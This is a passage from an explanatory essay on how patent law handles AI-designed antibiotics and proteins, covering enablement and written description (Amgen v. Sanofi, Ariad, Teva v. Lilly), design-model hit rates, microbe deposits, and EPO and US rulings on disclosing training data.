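The team then made 74 variants of NG1 to see which parts of the molecule mattered. Only eight worked, and those needed at least 32 times the concentration that NG1 did. The results showed some patterns. For example, variants with two chlorine atoms in neighboring positions on one ring worked better than variants with the two atoms farther apart.

The NG1 results complicate Seymore's penicillin example, in which knowing the mechanism lets a skilled person predict which related molecules will work. The researchers had a likely target and close relatives of a working molecule, but almost 90 percent of the relatives failed. An inventor claiming a class around NG1 would need structural rules like the one about chlorine, as well as the name of the target.

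A model designed DN1 without starting from a fragment. The team obtained 22 of the model's designs, and six worked against *Staphylococcus aureus*. DN1, the most potent, reduced drug-resistant skin infections in mice. It disrupts the voltage across the bacterial membrane, stiffens the membrane and changes its shape, as seen under an electron microscope. These experiments show the damage but do not identify a molecule that DN1 binds to, and the Collins Lab's summary names no target.

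The gonorrhea compounds from 2026 also differ in whether their protein targets are known. Karolinska Institutet's *AI helps identify new antibiotic candidates against drug resistant gonorrhoea* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers used the PISA assay to find A1's target. MP20, which still has no known protein target, lowered the number of bacteria on a chip lined with human vaginal cells. The assay works well for a drug that binds one protein, but it is much less helpful for a drug that acts on the membrane, a mixture of fats and many proteins.

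### Enterololin: asking a model for the target

Jonathan Stokes, the first author of the halicin paper, now runs a laboratory at McMaster University in Canada. In 2025 that laboratory reported enterololin, an antibiotic that kills *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. This could help people with Crohn's disease, because ordinary antibiotics can make their symptoms worse. The researchers found enterololin without AI. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, they screened about 11,000 molecules in the laboratory and filtered the results by properties such as molecular weight. Like halicin, enterololin had previously been studied as an enzyme inhibitor.

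The researchers then turned to AI, using DiffDock, a model from Barzilay's group that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. It starts with a guess about the molecule's position and refines it step by step to find the most likely fit. Dillon (2025) writes in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* that DiffDock took 100 seconds to predict that enterololin attacks LolCDE, a group of proteins that certain bacteria need in order to move fat-bearing proteins to their outer membrane.

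The laboratory then tested the prediction. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* lists three kinds of experiment:

- The researchers grew *E. coli* with enterololin until resistant mutants appeared, and found that the mutations were in the genes for LolCDE.
- They measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off in response to the drug, and found disruption in the transport system that LolCDE belongs to.
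- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less LolCDE, and the results again pointed to the same system.

The first experiment is probably the most convincing, because the mutations arose on their own and could have turned up in any gene. The same experiment had failed with halicin.

Stokes told Dillon that a thorough study of a drug's mechanism can take up to two years and cost around $2 million, while this one took six months and cost $60,000. MIT CSAIL says such studies usually take 18 months to two years or more. Stokes is comparing a single project with his own estimate of a typical one, and his company, Stoked Bio, has licensed the drug.

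It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from DiffDock. The resistant mutants would have pointed to LolCDE without any prediction, and the laboratory had a head start because its earlier antibiotic, abaucin, acts on the same transport system. Stokes describes the benefit modestly, saying that the prediction took the guesswork out of deciding what to do next and that researchers can't yet assume these models are right.

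DiffDock is a neural network whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, but that matters little here because it made a specific prediction about bacteria that the laboratory could check. If the prediction had been wrong, the mutations would probably have appeared in other genes and the researchers would have lost a few months. An applicant could cite the mutants without mentioning DiffDock.

### How long the ignorance lasts

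For antibiotics that attack a particular protein, the mechanism now seems to stay unknown only briefly. Researchers had identified a likely target for each of NG1, A1 and enterololin by the time they published. If six months is a realistic time for finding a target, a team could make a provisional filing as soon as a compound worked and find the target before the full application was due a year later. The added material would get the later filing date, but the compound would keep the earlier one. This somewhat weakens the argument that requiring a mechanism would delay filing, at least for this group of drugs. Teams also have a commercial reason to find the mechanism, because chemists need it to improve a drug and regulators use it when they assess the drug.

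The outlook is less clear for compounds that act on membranes, such as halicin, DN1 and MP20. For each of these, researchers can describe the damage but have no single protein that explains it. DiffDock would not have helped much with halicin, because it predicts how a molecule fits into a protein, and halicin may not need to fit into one. Researchers may well fill in more of the details, but no method comparable to the PISA assay or DiffDock has made that quick.

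As with A1, finding out what halicin does to bacteria did not explain why the network scored it highly. Some later researchers have tried to build models whose choices can be traced to parts of a molecule, as in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*.

Most of the mechanisms that remain unknown will probably be those of compounds that nobody chooses to develop. At $60,000 each, studying the mechanisms of 100 promising molecules would cost $6 million, so a laboratory will usually study only its best few. The halicin patent application already covers more than a dozen other compounds. If the patent office allows those claims, their owners could keep others from selling medicines based on these compounds for years without having any reason to find out how they work.

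## Amgen v. Sanofi and patents on designed proteins

The halicin applicants listed their compounds one by one because the compounds had no common structure to claim. Amgen, a biotechnology company, had found a group of antibodies with a common function and tried to claim every antibody with that function. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). The decision now largely determines whether a company that designs proteins with AI can claim more than the exact proteins it lists.

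### Amgen's claim

PCSK9 is a protein that destroys LDL receptors, which remove "bad" cholesterol from the blood. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular target. If it sticks to the right part of PCSK9, PCSK9 can no longer attach to the receptors and the patient's cholesterol falls. Amgen developed one such antibody, Repatha, and the French company Sanofi developed another, Praluent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), each company got a patent in 2011 on its own antibody, identified by its amino acid sequence.

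Amgen also got patents on a class of antibodies that included both drugs. Volpe Koenig's *Amgen v. Sanofi* reproduces one of the claims, which covers any isolated monoclonal antibody (one whose copies are all identical) that binds PCSK9 at position 237 or 238 and blocks it from binding the receptor. The claim specifies where the antibody binds and what it blocks, but not the antibody's structure. Amgen sued Sanofi for infringement, and Sanofi replied that the patents didn't enable the class.

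The patents gave the sequences of 26 antibodies. The justices did not doubt that a skilled person could make those 26, since a sequence is effectively a recipe. The trouble was the rest of the class, potentially millions of antibodies, for which Amgen offered two methods:

- The "roadmap" told scientists to generate a range of antibodies in the laboratory, test which ones bind PCSK9, test which of those bind the right region, and then test which of those block the receptor.
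- "Conservative substitution" told them to start from one of the known antibodies, replace selected amino acids, and test whether the altered antibody still works.

The Court held unanimously that the two methods were "little more than two research assignments". It accepted that they could in theory produce every antibody in the class. But antibody science was unpredictable, and researchers had to test an antibody to know whether changing one amino acid had destroyed its function. Amgen had explained how to search for antibodies but not which ones the search would find. The roadmap would need few changes to apply to a target other than PCSK9, so it conveyed little of what Amgen had learned.

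Justice Gorsuch drew the principle from older cases. Samuel Morse could patent the telegraphs he invented, but not every use of electric current to communicate at a distance, because he hadn't described how to achieve them all. Taft's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit's Decision in Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* quotes the rule that the broader the monopoly a party demands, "the more it must enable".

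According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argued that the ruling punishes fundamental breakthroughs, since the more antibodies a discovery covers, the harder it is to patent. Supporters replied that inventors should get patents on what they did, not on what someone could do. The Court said that arguments about incentives were for Congress. Some companies have since asked the patent office to reissue their patents with narrower claims, and new applications tend to include narrow claims alongside broad ones.

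### A quality common to the class

The decision does not rule out claims to a class. The justices relied on a nineteenth-century case about light bulbs, in which the patent covered any "carbonized fibrous or textile material" used as the glowing filament. Most such materials did not work. The patent owner had not disclosed "a common quality" that suited fibrous and textile materials to the job, and Thomas Edison had to find out by laborious experiment that bamboo worked very well. This implies that the claim might have survived if the owner had identified and disclosed such a quality. Schwabe's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* also notes that a set of examples may sometimes be enough, and that a patent doesn't fail merely because readers must do some adapting and testing.

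For PCSK9, a common quality might have been a rule about the loops at the tips of an antibody, which touch the target. If Amgen had shown that any antibody with a certain pattern of amino acids in one loop attaches to the right region, a reader could have written down new members of the class without testing them first. Amgen had 26 examples but no such rule.

A company that designs proteins with AI is usually in the same position as Amgen, because the model outputs a list of sequences without the rule that connects them. Interpretability research may be able to extract such a rule from the model, and Seymore's proposal to grant broader claims to inventors who disclose a mechanism would give companies a reason to look for one.

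Without a rule, an applicant can try to claim a listed protein together with its close relatives. A claim might cover a protein of 100 amino acids and any version at least 90 percent identical to it that still binds the target. But there are about 10²⁶ ways to change exactly ten of the 100 amino acids, and readers would have to discover which of those versions still bind.

### How many tests a binder takes

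Claiming a single designed protein is comparatively easy. A laboratory can order DNA that encodes the listed sequence, put it into cells and collect the protein. It doesn't need the model or any theory of why the protein binds, so a patent application that gives the sequence, a use and the test results probably satisfies section 112 even if no one can explain the design.

But such a patent is narrow, and design models make it easier to get around. *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields (2025)* describes a model called FuncBind, which redesigned one loop of a known antibody. The researchers had 190 designs made. Of these, 42 percent had measurable binding strength, another 12 percent bound too poorly to measure, and the best bound the target about five times more strongly than the original antibody. A competitor could do the same to a patented sequence. Masur and Ouellette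 worry about a rival who changes an atom or two, and that worry is greater when software can suggest the changes.

The same models raise the possibility that a class claim is no longer so hard to enable. The Court objected to trial and error, and design models need far fewer trials. Researchers report this as a hit rate, the share of designs that turn out to bind when the laboratory tests them. If each design binds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n designs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving gives the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one binder:

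n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

According to Pharma Focus Europe's *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough, Achieving Fully De Novo Antibody Design* (2025), earlier methods of designing antibodies from scratch had hit rates below 0.1 percent. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports a 16 percent hit rate for Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies for a target without first seeing test results for that target. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, a laboratory would need 2,995 tests at a 0.1 percent hit rate but only 18 at 16 percent, which fit on one 24-well plate.

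*SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports hit rates of 70 to 80 percent on two drug targets for small designed proteins, which are generally easier to design than antibodies. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that fold and bind a target much as an antibody does. The agents ran three rounds of design and testing against the protein myoglobin, using each round's results to plan the next.

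| Designs | Share that bound | Tests for a 95% chance of one binder |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies from scratch, before Chai-2 | 0.1% at best | 2,995 |
| Aptamers, round 2 | 3.7% | 80 |
| Aptamers, round 1 | 10.2% | 28 |
| Antibodies from scratch, Chai-2 | 16% | 18 |
| Aptamers, round 3 | 33.5% | 8 |
| One redesigned loop of a known antibody, FuncBind | 42% | 6 |
| Small proteins, SeedProteo | 70% | 3 |

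The figure of 18 is optimistic because the formula assumes the same hit rate for every target. Chai's researchers tested up to about 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If every target had a 16 percent hit rate, 20 tests would miss only about 3 percent of the time, so one or two of the 52 targets would have had no binder, but more than half had none. The results look more like a hit rate of 30 percent or higher on some targets and close to zero on others, and a reader of a patent can't tell beforehand which kind of target they have.

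Amgen claimed only antibodies that bind a particular region and also block the receptor. If half of Chai-2's binders for a target met both requirements, the effective hit rate would be 8 percent and the number of tests would rise to 36, which is still a small experiment.

*TorchCraft* (2026) is some evidence that difficult targets are becoming rarer. Its researchers designed small binding proteins by running a structure-prediction model in reverse to search for sequences that the model predicts will fit the target. They generated 3,000 designs for each of four targets, used computer scores to choose which to make, and found binders for all four. But four targets is a small number, and the researchers specified in advance where on each target the protein should attach.

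### One binder or the whole class

A patent owner could argue from these numbers that a class like Amgen's is now enabled, at least in an application filed today. The skilled person has whatever tools the field has on the filing date, and anyone can use SeedProteo through a website. An application that named the target and the binding site and told the reader to run a public model would let that reader make new members of the class in a few weeks. *Wands*, the source of the eight factors, also involved antibodies defined by function. The inventors had fully tested nine cell lines, and four made antibodies that met the claim. The patent office divided those four by all 143 lines the inventors had kept to get a 2.8 percent success rate, but the court refused to count untested lines as failures. SeedProteo's hit rate is well above four in nine.

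The opposing argument is that a research assignment remains one even when a computer does part of it. At a 16 percent hit rate, 84 of every 100 designs fail, and nobody knows which until a laboratory tests them. This is the unpredictability that troubled the Supreme Court. In the aptamer project, for example, the hit rate fell from 10.2 to 3.7 percent in the second round, after extra tests removed molecules that stuck to the laboratory's materials rather than the target. It recovered to 33.5 percent only when the agents had more laboratory results to learn from. The researchers also checked whether existing prediction software could have replaced the laboratory rounds, and found that designing with laboratory feedback did better.

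FuncBind resembles Amgen's second method, since both change part of a known antibody. On a target with a rigid binding site, the designs that worked kept about 55 percent of the original loop's amino acids on average, compared with 38 percent for those that failed. This tendency is useful but too loose to be a "common quality", and on a target with a flexible site the difference was only about six percentage points.

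The size of the class matters as well. Suppose it contains a million antibodies, at the low end of the "potentially millions" in *Amgen*. Making them all would take a billion tests at a hit rate of 0.1 percent and 6.25 million at 16 percent, even if the model never proposed the same antibody twice. AI would have cut the work by a factor of 160, but it would still be far beyond any reasonable budget. A model may also never propose some members of the class. The owner of a broad claim could then sue over an antibody that nobody could have reached by following the patent.

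The two sides disagree mainly about what the reader has to be able to do. Design models do much to enable a class of proteins if the reader only has to obtain some further members with modest effort, but not if the text has to put every member within reach. The Supreme Court took the more demanding view, so the opponents of broad claims probably have the better argument in the United States. A hit rate close to 100 percent for every kind of member would weaken their case considerably.

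A patent owner who wins this argument then has difficulty with another requirement of US law, that the invention would not have been obvious to a skilled person. If any competent laboratory can get a binder by typing a target into a public website, a competitor will argue that the binder was obvious once the target was known. The owner then has to show some other contribution, such as the discovery that blocking the target treats a disease.

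### Written description and invented examples

A claim to a class must also meet the written description requirement. The leading case on classes of molecules is the full Federal Circuit's decision in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), and the court's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026) restates the *Ariad* test. An applicant who claims a class must disclose either a representative number of its members or structural features common to them, so that a skilled person can "visualize or recognize" what belongs to it. The number required depends on the invention.

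Ariad's patent covered methods of using any substance to reduce the activity of NF-κB, a protein that switches genes on. Ariad suggested three types of molecule that might work, but gave no adequate examples of two of them and too little evidence that the third reduced NF-κB activity. The court held that Ariad had described a goal and a few hypotheses, not an invention it possessed.

An AI system can now produce what Ariad's patent lacked with almost no effort. TorchCraft's 3,000 designs per target would supply specific sequences for a patent application, and a language model could write a convincing description of an experiment for each one. *Ariad* does not forbid this outright, since an inventor can possess an invention without having made it, and the patent office accepts prophetic examples if they are not written in the past tense.

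Amgen had tested 26 antibodies. Suppose an applicant lists 26 untested designs from a model with a 16 percent hit rate. On average, about four will work. The chance that at least one works is about 99 percent, and the chance that all 26 do is practically zero, but neither the applicant nor the reader knows which ones work. The list is therefore a weak basis for saying that the inventor possessed a class, and an examiner with a day or two for the whole application cannot sort the good designs from the bad.

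Invented examples can also do harm outside the patent. A scientist who reads one years later may mistake a prediction for an experimental result and waste months on it. Publishing a sequence also probably prevents anyone else from patenting that exact protein as new, even if the company that published it never learned that it worked. At a 16 percent hit rate, 3,000 published designs would include about 480 working proteins that nobody had identified and nobody could claim any longer.

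The simplest remedy is to label each example as tested or predicted, which would be clearer than relying on readers to notice a verb's tense. To show how much to trust the predictions, an applicant could also test a random sample of the list and report the result. If 16 out of 100 sampled designs bind, the true rate is probably between about 9 and 23 percent, and a reader can work out how many to order. Examiners could also refuse to count untested designs towards the "representative number" in *Ariad*, while still letting applicants include them. This rule would hurt small companies most, because they can afford fewer tests, but testing a hundred small proteins costs far less than developing a drug.

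### Claims to a use

Teva and Eli Lilly both sell antibodies that prevent migraine by blocking CGRP, a protein involved in headaches. Bloomberg Law's *Teva's $177 Million Drug Patent Verdict Reinstated on Appeal* (2026) reports that a jury found that Lilly's drug Emgality infringed three Teva patents. The trial judge then set the verdict aside, ruling that the patents met neither the written description nor the enablement requirement. The Federal Circuit restored the verdict in April 2026.

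On its face, Teva's claim looks as broad as Amgen's. It covers treating headache with any humanized antibody that blocks CGRP, where "humanized" means altered from a mouse antibody so that the human immune system will not reject it. The patents disclosed a single humanized antibody, called G1. But Teva had claimed the use of the antibodies to treat headache, and not the antibodies themselves. In the judges' view, the jury could reasonably have found three things that made this acceptable:

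- Scientists already knew mouse antibodies that blocked CGRP and how to make more. One was for sale in a catalog.
- Humanizing a mouse antibody was routine.
- A skilled reader would have understood that every humanized antibody that blocks CGRP treats headache.

The court relied on older decisions about known ingredients used in new methods. In *In re Herschler* (1979), an inventor had found that the chemical DMSO carries steroids through the skin. He named only one steroid, but that court allowed a claim covering the method with any steroid, because even steroids that differ greatly as drugs behave alike when DMSO carries them through the skin.

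On enablement, the Federal Circuit assumed in Lilly's favor that finding every antibody in the class would take undue experimentation, but decided that this did not matter. The relevant research was finding which of the antibodies treat headache, and Teva had done that because they all do. Making the rest was "extra credit". The judges distinguished *Idenix v. Gilead* (2019), where the claim covered treating hepatitis C with any of many thousands of related compounds. Only some of those worked, so a reader would have had to screen them.

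Lilly's own earlier statements helped defeat its argument. When it challenged Teva's separate patents on the antibodies, it told the patent office that such antibodies were "well known" and that humanizing them was routine. Lilly won, and those patents were held invalid as obvious. The jury in the infringement case could then rely on the same statements to find that readers of Teva's patents already knew how to make the antibodies.

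*Teva* helps some owners of AI-designed proteins but probably not most. If binders of a target are already well known and a company finds a new disease that they all treat, it can claim the use of the whole class, including new members designed by other people's models. A company whose model has produced the first binders of a new target can't do this, because no well-known class exists. The hypothetical claim to treating gonorrhea with any compound that blocks alanine racemase would have the same problem. The court also distinguished Teva's patents from claims to achieving a result with anything that achieves it, such as reducing a protein's activity with any substance that reduces it.

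Foley & Lardner's *Pharmaceutical Method-of-Use Claims After Teva v. Eli Lilly and In re Xencor* (2026) contrasts *Teva* with *In re Xencor* (2025), which reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. Xencor had presented treatment with a certain class of antibodies as already known, but the judges did not accept that it was. Teva had also won a jury verdict, so Lilly had to show that no reasonable jury could have found for Teva, an advantage that an applicant arguing with an examiner does not have.

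### Products that nobody knew about at filing

Design models improve quickly, so a patent filed today may be asserted against products designed by models that don't exist yet. The Federal Circuit considered later technology in *In re Entresto* (2025). Novartis had patented a combination of two heart drugs, valsartan and sacubitril. The generic manufacturer MSN made a version that joins the two compounds with weak bonds in a single complex. According to Sterne Kessler's *In re Entresto*, nobody knew of such complexes until four years after the patent's priority date, the date courts use to judge what the field knew. After the trial court gave the claim's phrase "in combination" its ordinary meaning, MSN conceded infringement. The trial court then held the patent invalid because its text did not describe such a complex.

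The Federal Circuit reversed. According to Mondaq's *Written Description and Enablement Depend on What a Patent Claims*, the court reasoned that courts must compare a patent's text with what the patent claims, not with every feature of the products that fall within the claim. Novartis had claimed and described the two drugs in combination. It did not have to describe or enable a complex that nobody had discovered, even though its patent covered one. In August 2025, MSN asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that neither that Court nor the full Federal Circuit had settled the disclosure rules for later technology.

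The decision is much more useful to the owner of a patent on one designed protein than to the owner of a patent on a class of them. If someone discovers in 2030 that a protein patented in 2026 works best when it pairs up with a second copy of itself, the patent may well cover the pair even though it doesn't mention it. But if the 2026 patent claims a class of binders, a binder that a model designs in 2030 is a new member of that class, so a court could still ask whether the patent showed readers how to make things like it.

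### The same antibodies in Europe

Amgen did better in Europe with a similar class of antibodies. Sanofi and its partner Regeneron challenged a European patent in the same family at the Unified Patent Court, which many EU countries share. The claim, reproduced in IPKat's *UPC Court of Appeal tackles broad functional antibody claims (UPC_CoA_529/2024)* (2025), covers antibodies that bind the catalytic domain of PCSK9 and block the receptor, for use in treating high cholesterol and related heart disease. It gives no sequence for any antibody. A lower division of the court revoked the patent as obvious, but the appeal judges restored it in November 2025.

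The UPC Court of Appeal (2025) asked whether a skilled person could reproduce the invention from the text without inventive effort or undue burden. For a class defined by function, the patent need only teach one technical concept that lets the reader obtain suitable members, even if some members cannot be obtained. Sanofi pointed to antibodies that imitate the part of the receptor that PCSK9 binds, which one of Amgen's own inventors had called tricky to make. The judges replied that tricky did not mean impossible, and that Amgen did not have to enable every conceivable antibody. They considered a reasonable amount of trial and error normal, so they accepted the roadmap's style of instruction, which the US Supreme Court had found inadequate.

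The burden of proof also mattered. Sanofi had to show that readers of the patent would fail, and it submitted no evidence of a failed attempt. It had also argued that the patent was obvious because producing and screening such antibodies was routine. The judges noted that this had to hold for sufficiency too, and Lilly had run into the same problem. Design models might make it cheaper for future challengers to collect evidence of failure. A plate of 20 designs that produced no binder would be a start, although a challenger would still have to show that the patent's own methods fail.

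Scientists' incomplete understanding of how PCSK9 worked helped Amgen answer the charge that its patent was obvious. In 2008 they knew that PCSK9 could destroy receptors in two ways, one inside the cell and one outside. Antibodies are too large to enter cells, so they could block only the outside route. According to one of the main earlier papers, nobody knew which route mattered more. The judges concluded that a skilled person could hope, but not reasonably expect, that an antibody would lower cholesterol enough to help patients. If someone had worked out the mechanism first, Amgen's patent might have been obvious. Sanofi and Regeneron later dropped their remaining challenges, and Lewis (2026), in *Divergence Resolved*, thinks a settlement was the likely reason.

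IPKat describes a "huge gulf" between the American and European treatment of antibodies. Part of the gap comes from the type of claim. The European claim that survived was limited to a medical use. Lewis reports that the European Patent Office had already rejected an earlier Amgen claim to the antibodies themselves as obvious, leaving the company with claims to specific sequences. *Teva* has moved American law somewhat closer to Europe's for uses of well-known classes, but the gap remains wide for new classes, which are what a design model usually produces. A company that designs the first binders of a new target might get a European claim to treating a disease with any binder of that target, but an American claim only to its listed sequences.

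Europe could become less generous to patentees as design tools spread. The appeal judges defined the skilled person in Amgen's case as a team experienced in drug discovery. A commenter on the IPKat blog pointed out that such teams now have commercial AI tools, and that an opponent might show that a routine run of one leads directly to the claimed antibody. That argument did not apply to Amgen because its priority date was January 2008.

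## Depositing what words cannot describe: microbes and trained models

Amgen could give readers instructions for making each of its 26 antibodies, but some inventions cannot be reproduced from written instructions alone. A chemist who finds a soil microbe that makes an antibiotic can describe its color, shape and diet in detail without helping anyone else find it. Patent law therefore lets inventors deposit the microbe itself. Trained neural networks raise a similar problem, and in 2019 WIPO asked whether a deposit system like the one for microorganisms would be useful for algorithms.

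### A microbe in Peoria

In 1961 four scientists at the drug company Upjohn applied for a US patent on two antibiotics, sparsogenin and sparsogenin A, and on a way of making them by fermentation with a new strain of the soil bacterium *Streptomyces*. About three months earlier they had sent the microbe to a US Department of Agriculture collection in Peoria, Illinois, which numbered it NRRL 2940, and they gave this number in the application. Everyone agreed that a skilled person who had the microbe could follow the rest of the instructions.

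The patent office refused the application because, on the filing date, the public could not get the microbe without Upjohn's permission. The company had asked the collection to withhold it until a patent issued. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed the refusal in *Application of Alexander D. Argoudelis* (1970), usually called *In re Argoudelis*.

The judges explained that written instructions for getting the microbe from nature could only describe a screening program like the one that had found it. A reader who repeated the search might take a very long time to find the microbe, or never find it. In 2023 the Supreme Court objected to Amgen's "roadmap" for much the same reason. Upjohn avoided the objection because it had supplied the microbe itself.

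The judges also saw no reason to make Upjohn give the public its starting material at filing, when applicants in other fields don't have to disclose anything to the public until the patent issues. Judge Baldwin, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the enablement requirement serves two purposes. It ensures that the public gets something in return for the patent, which matters only from the day the patent issues. It also shows that the inventor had finished inventing by the filing date, and a microbe already in a public collection is good evidence of that.

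The patent office's most reasonable worry was that the culture might die and leave a patent nobody could follow. The court thought this too speculative, since a government depository had contracted to keep the culture permanently and nothing suggested that it would deteriorate. Nobody in the case asked why this strain makes sparsogenin. The applicants did not have to explain that, because an inventor need not know why an invention works.

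### When to deposit, who gets samples and for how long

After *Argoudelis*, the patent office accepted deposits made by the filing date in a depository that would keep them permanently and give the public access once the patent was granted. *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985), which quotes these rules, relaxed the deadline. Lundak had deposited a human cell line about a week after filing, and the Federal Circuit accepted this because the cells had existed all along and he had told the office about them. US applicants may now deposit at any time before the patent issues, if they state that the material is what they described at filing. Once the patent issues, anyone can order a sample.

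The US court accepted a culture held in a foreign country in *Feldman v. Aunstrup* (1975), but other countries could insist on a deposit of their own, so an inventor who filed in ten countries might have needed ten deposits. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 solved this problem by requiring each member country to accept a deposit made at any depositary recognized under the treaty, wherever it is. The depositary must keep the culture for at least thirty years, or until at least five years after the most recent request for a sample, whichever is later.

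Europe has a stricter deadline for deposits and makes samples available sooner. The applicant must make the deposit by the filing date, and European Patent Office (EPO) rules allow sixteen months to supply its details. Samples become available when the office publishes the application, although the applicant can restrict them to independent experts until the patent is granted. Anyone who receives a sample must promise to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on while the patent lasts.

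Deposits are also optional if the text is good enough. In *Amgen Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co.* (1991), the Federal Circuit held that the best-mode rule did not require Amgen to deposit the hamster cells it used to make the drug erythropoietin. The trial court had found that no scientist could duplicate those cells exactly but that skilled people could make others with similar output, and the Federal Circuit considered that sufficient.

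The same court extended deposits to written description in *Enzo Biochem v. Gen-Probe* (2002). Enzo had found pieces of DNA that stick much more strongly to the DNA of the gonorrhea bacterium than to that of its close relative, the meningitis bacterium. It deposited three of them but did not write out their sequences. In April the judges ruled that a deposit could help with enablement but could not describe an invention. In July they reversed themselves, ruling that citing the deposits adequately described the three pieces because a reader could order the samples and find out the sequences. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the three samples also described Enzo's broader claims, which covered any DNA with the same binding preference.

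*Enzo* therefore let an inventor describe a molecule without writing down its structure. It did not settle how broad a class an inventor can claim from a few samples, the problem Amgen faced with its 26 antibodies.

### A blood-pressure network and a waste pit

The first important European decision on training data concerned a method of measuring how much blood the heart pumps. ARC Seibersdorf Research, an Austrian company, wanted to use a neural network to convert a blood-pressure curve, measured somewhere convenient such as the arm, into the pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. All the company wrote about the training was that the data should cover patients of many ages, body types and states of health, so that the network would not become too specialized.

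In *T 0161/18* (2020), an EPO board of appeal found a patent application insufficient because the applicant had not disclosed which data were suitable for training its neural network, or even one suitable data set. A skilled person therefore could not reproduce the training. The vague disclosure also weakened the applicant's case on obviousness, because the board would not credit the network's claimed gain in precision when it depended on training the applicant had not described.

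The decision gives few reasons. The board raised the disclosure point itself, and the company asked for a ruling without replying to it. The board also cited a 2001 paper in which researchers had already trained a network to estimate aortic pressure from a pulse at the wrist. It is a little awkward to hold both that a skilled person could not train a network and that using one was obvious. The two holdings may be compatible, because in Europe the skilled person fills gaps from common general knowledge, which usually doesn't include a single conference paper, but the board did not discuss this. The law firm Maucher Jenkins argues that the board should have left the objection out or invited the company to prove the effect with later evidence. Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, thought the decision deserved great attention. Some observers expected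 the EPO to become much stricter, but Maucher Jenkins does not think it did.

Another board gave much fuller reasons in *T 0048/24* (2025). The Japanese company Ebara had patented a device that learns from pictures of rubbish in a pit and estimates the composition of the rubbish in a new picture, to help incinerator operators. Hitachi Zosen Inova, a competitor, opposed the patent. Ebara had claimed any "data of" a picture as the input, any "value representing composition" as the output, and any kind of model. The output could be a rough label such as "high-calorific" or a flammability score from 1 to 100.

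Ebara sent the board a detailed account of a working system, with sample pictures, training statistics, the learning method and its accuracy. The board accepted that this showed one way of making the invention work. But the account was not in the patent, and including it would not have saved the claim, because it did not help readers with the other outputs. A reader would have had to choose a type of input, an output and a model, then build, train and test the combination. With only ten options for each choice, that would mean 1,000 projects. The board revoked the patent, mainly because Ebara had given readers no guidance on where to start.

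The board said that machine learning needs no special rules, and that neither this decision nor *T 0161/18* sets general criteria. For example, a skilled person may be able to work out a suitable model if a patent clearly defines the inputs and outputs.

*T 1669/21* concerned a patent on predicting wear in the lining of a metal furnace. According to the EPO's digest of case law, the owner argued that it did not have to identify which measurements matter, because a model learns to predict without any knowledge of causes and filters out irrelevant inputs by itself. The board rejected this because the patent contained no working example, no criteria for choosing inputs and no account of how the owner had obtained its fairly small set of training data. The owner would have had a much better case for leaving out the causes if it had shown a model that worked.

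Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, in *Shedding light on the black box*, compare six such decisions and find the same fault in each. The applicants lost because they left out things that people can write down, such as the kind of data, the network design and the test results, not because nobody could explain the weights. Google's application for training a small model to imitate a large one, for example, did not indicate which designs suited which large models or how accurate the imitation would be.

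### Three American appeals

The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals from examiners' decisions, has made a similar distinction. *Disclosing the undisclosable* (Rao and Hopfinger, 2026) describes three of the board's rulings.

In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the claims included a model trained to predict which group a user belongs to. The examiner objected that the applicants had not supplied the algorithm. The board reversed because the applicants had disclosed the training inputs, the desired outputs and the use of the model, and a skilled person could choose any of several well-known models and train it in the usual way.

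In *Ex parte Allen* (2021), the board ruled against applicants who had claimed a system that reads a patient's medical records, lists the patient's medications and uses a scoring rubric to decide which to remove. They did not disclose how the system calculated the scores. They wrote that an expert might set the weights given to each score, or that a machine-learning process might learn them. Because the scoring was the supposed invention, the board did not let them leave readers to work it out. Law360 notes that naming known techniques, including natural language processing, did not help the applicants.

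In *Ex parte Lev* (2024), the board upheld a rejection for lack of enablement. The applicants used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fake data and another learns to tell it from real data, to find anomalies in unlabeled data. They argued that such networks were well known and that they needed to explain only their new way of manipulating the data. The board agreed that the technology was mature and the level of skill high. But the examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), the network's layout and any analysis of whether training would settle on a stable result. The applicants had themselves called the task "extremely complex" and had given no working example.

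The maturity of the technology alone does not easily explain why *Kirti* and *Lev* reached different results. The most likely explanation is that training a classifier on labeled examples usually works, while adversarial training often fails, so a reader needs more help to make it work.

### What Europe and China now ask for

The EPO's examination guidelines are more lenient than *T 0161/18* might suggest. Under the EPO's *Mathematical methods*, an applicant whose result depends on particular characteristics of the training data must disclose them, unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. The applicant generally need not disclose the data set itself. Todd and Hall (2024), in *Updated EPO Guidelines on AI*, quote a warning that too little detail can amount to "an invitation to a research programme". According to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, the latest revision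 adds that the application must make it credible that the invention achieves its stated purpose.

China's rules, in force since January 1, 2026, are more specific. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates them. An applicant who claims the building or training of a model should generally describe its necessary modules, layers or connections, and the training steps and parameters. An applicant who uses a model in a particular field should show how its inputs relate to its outputs.

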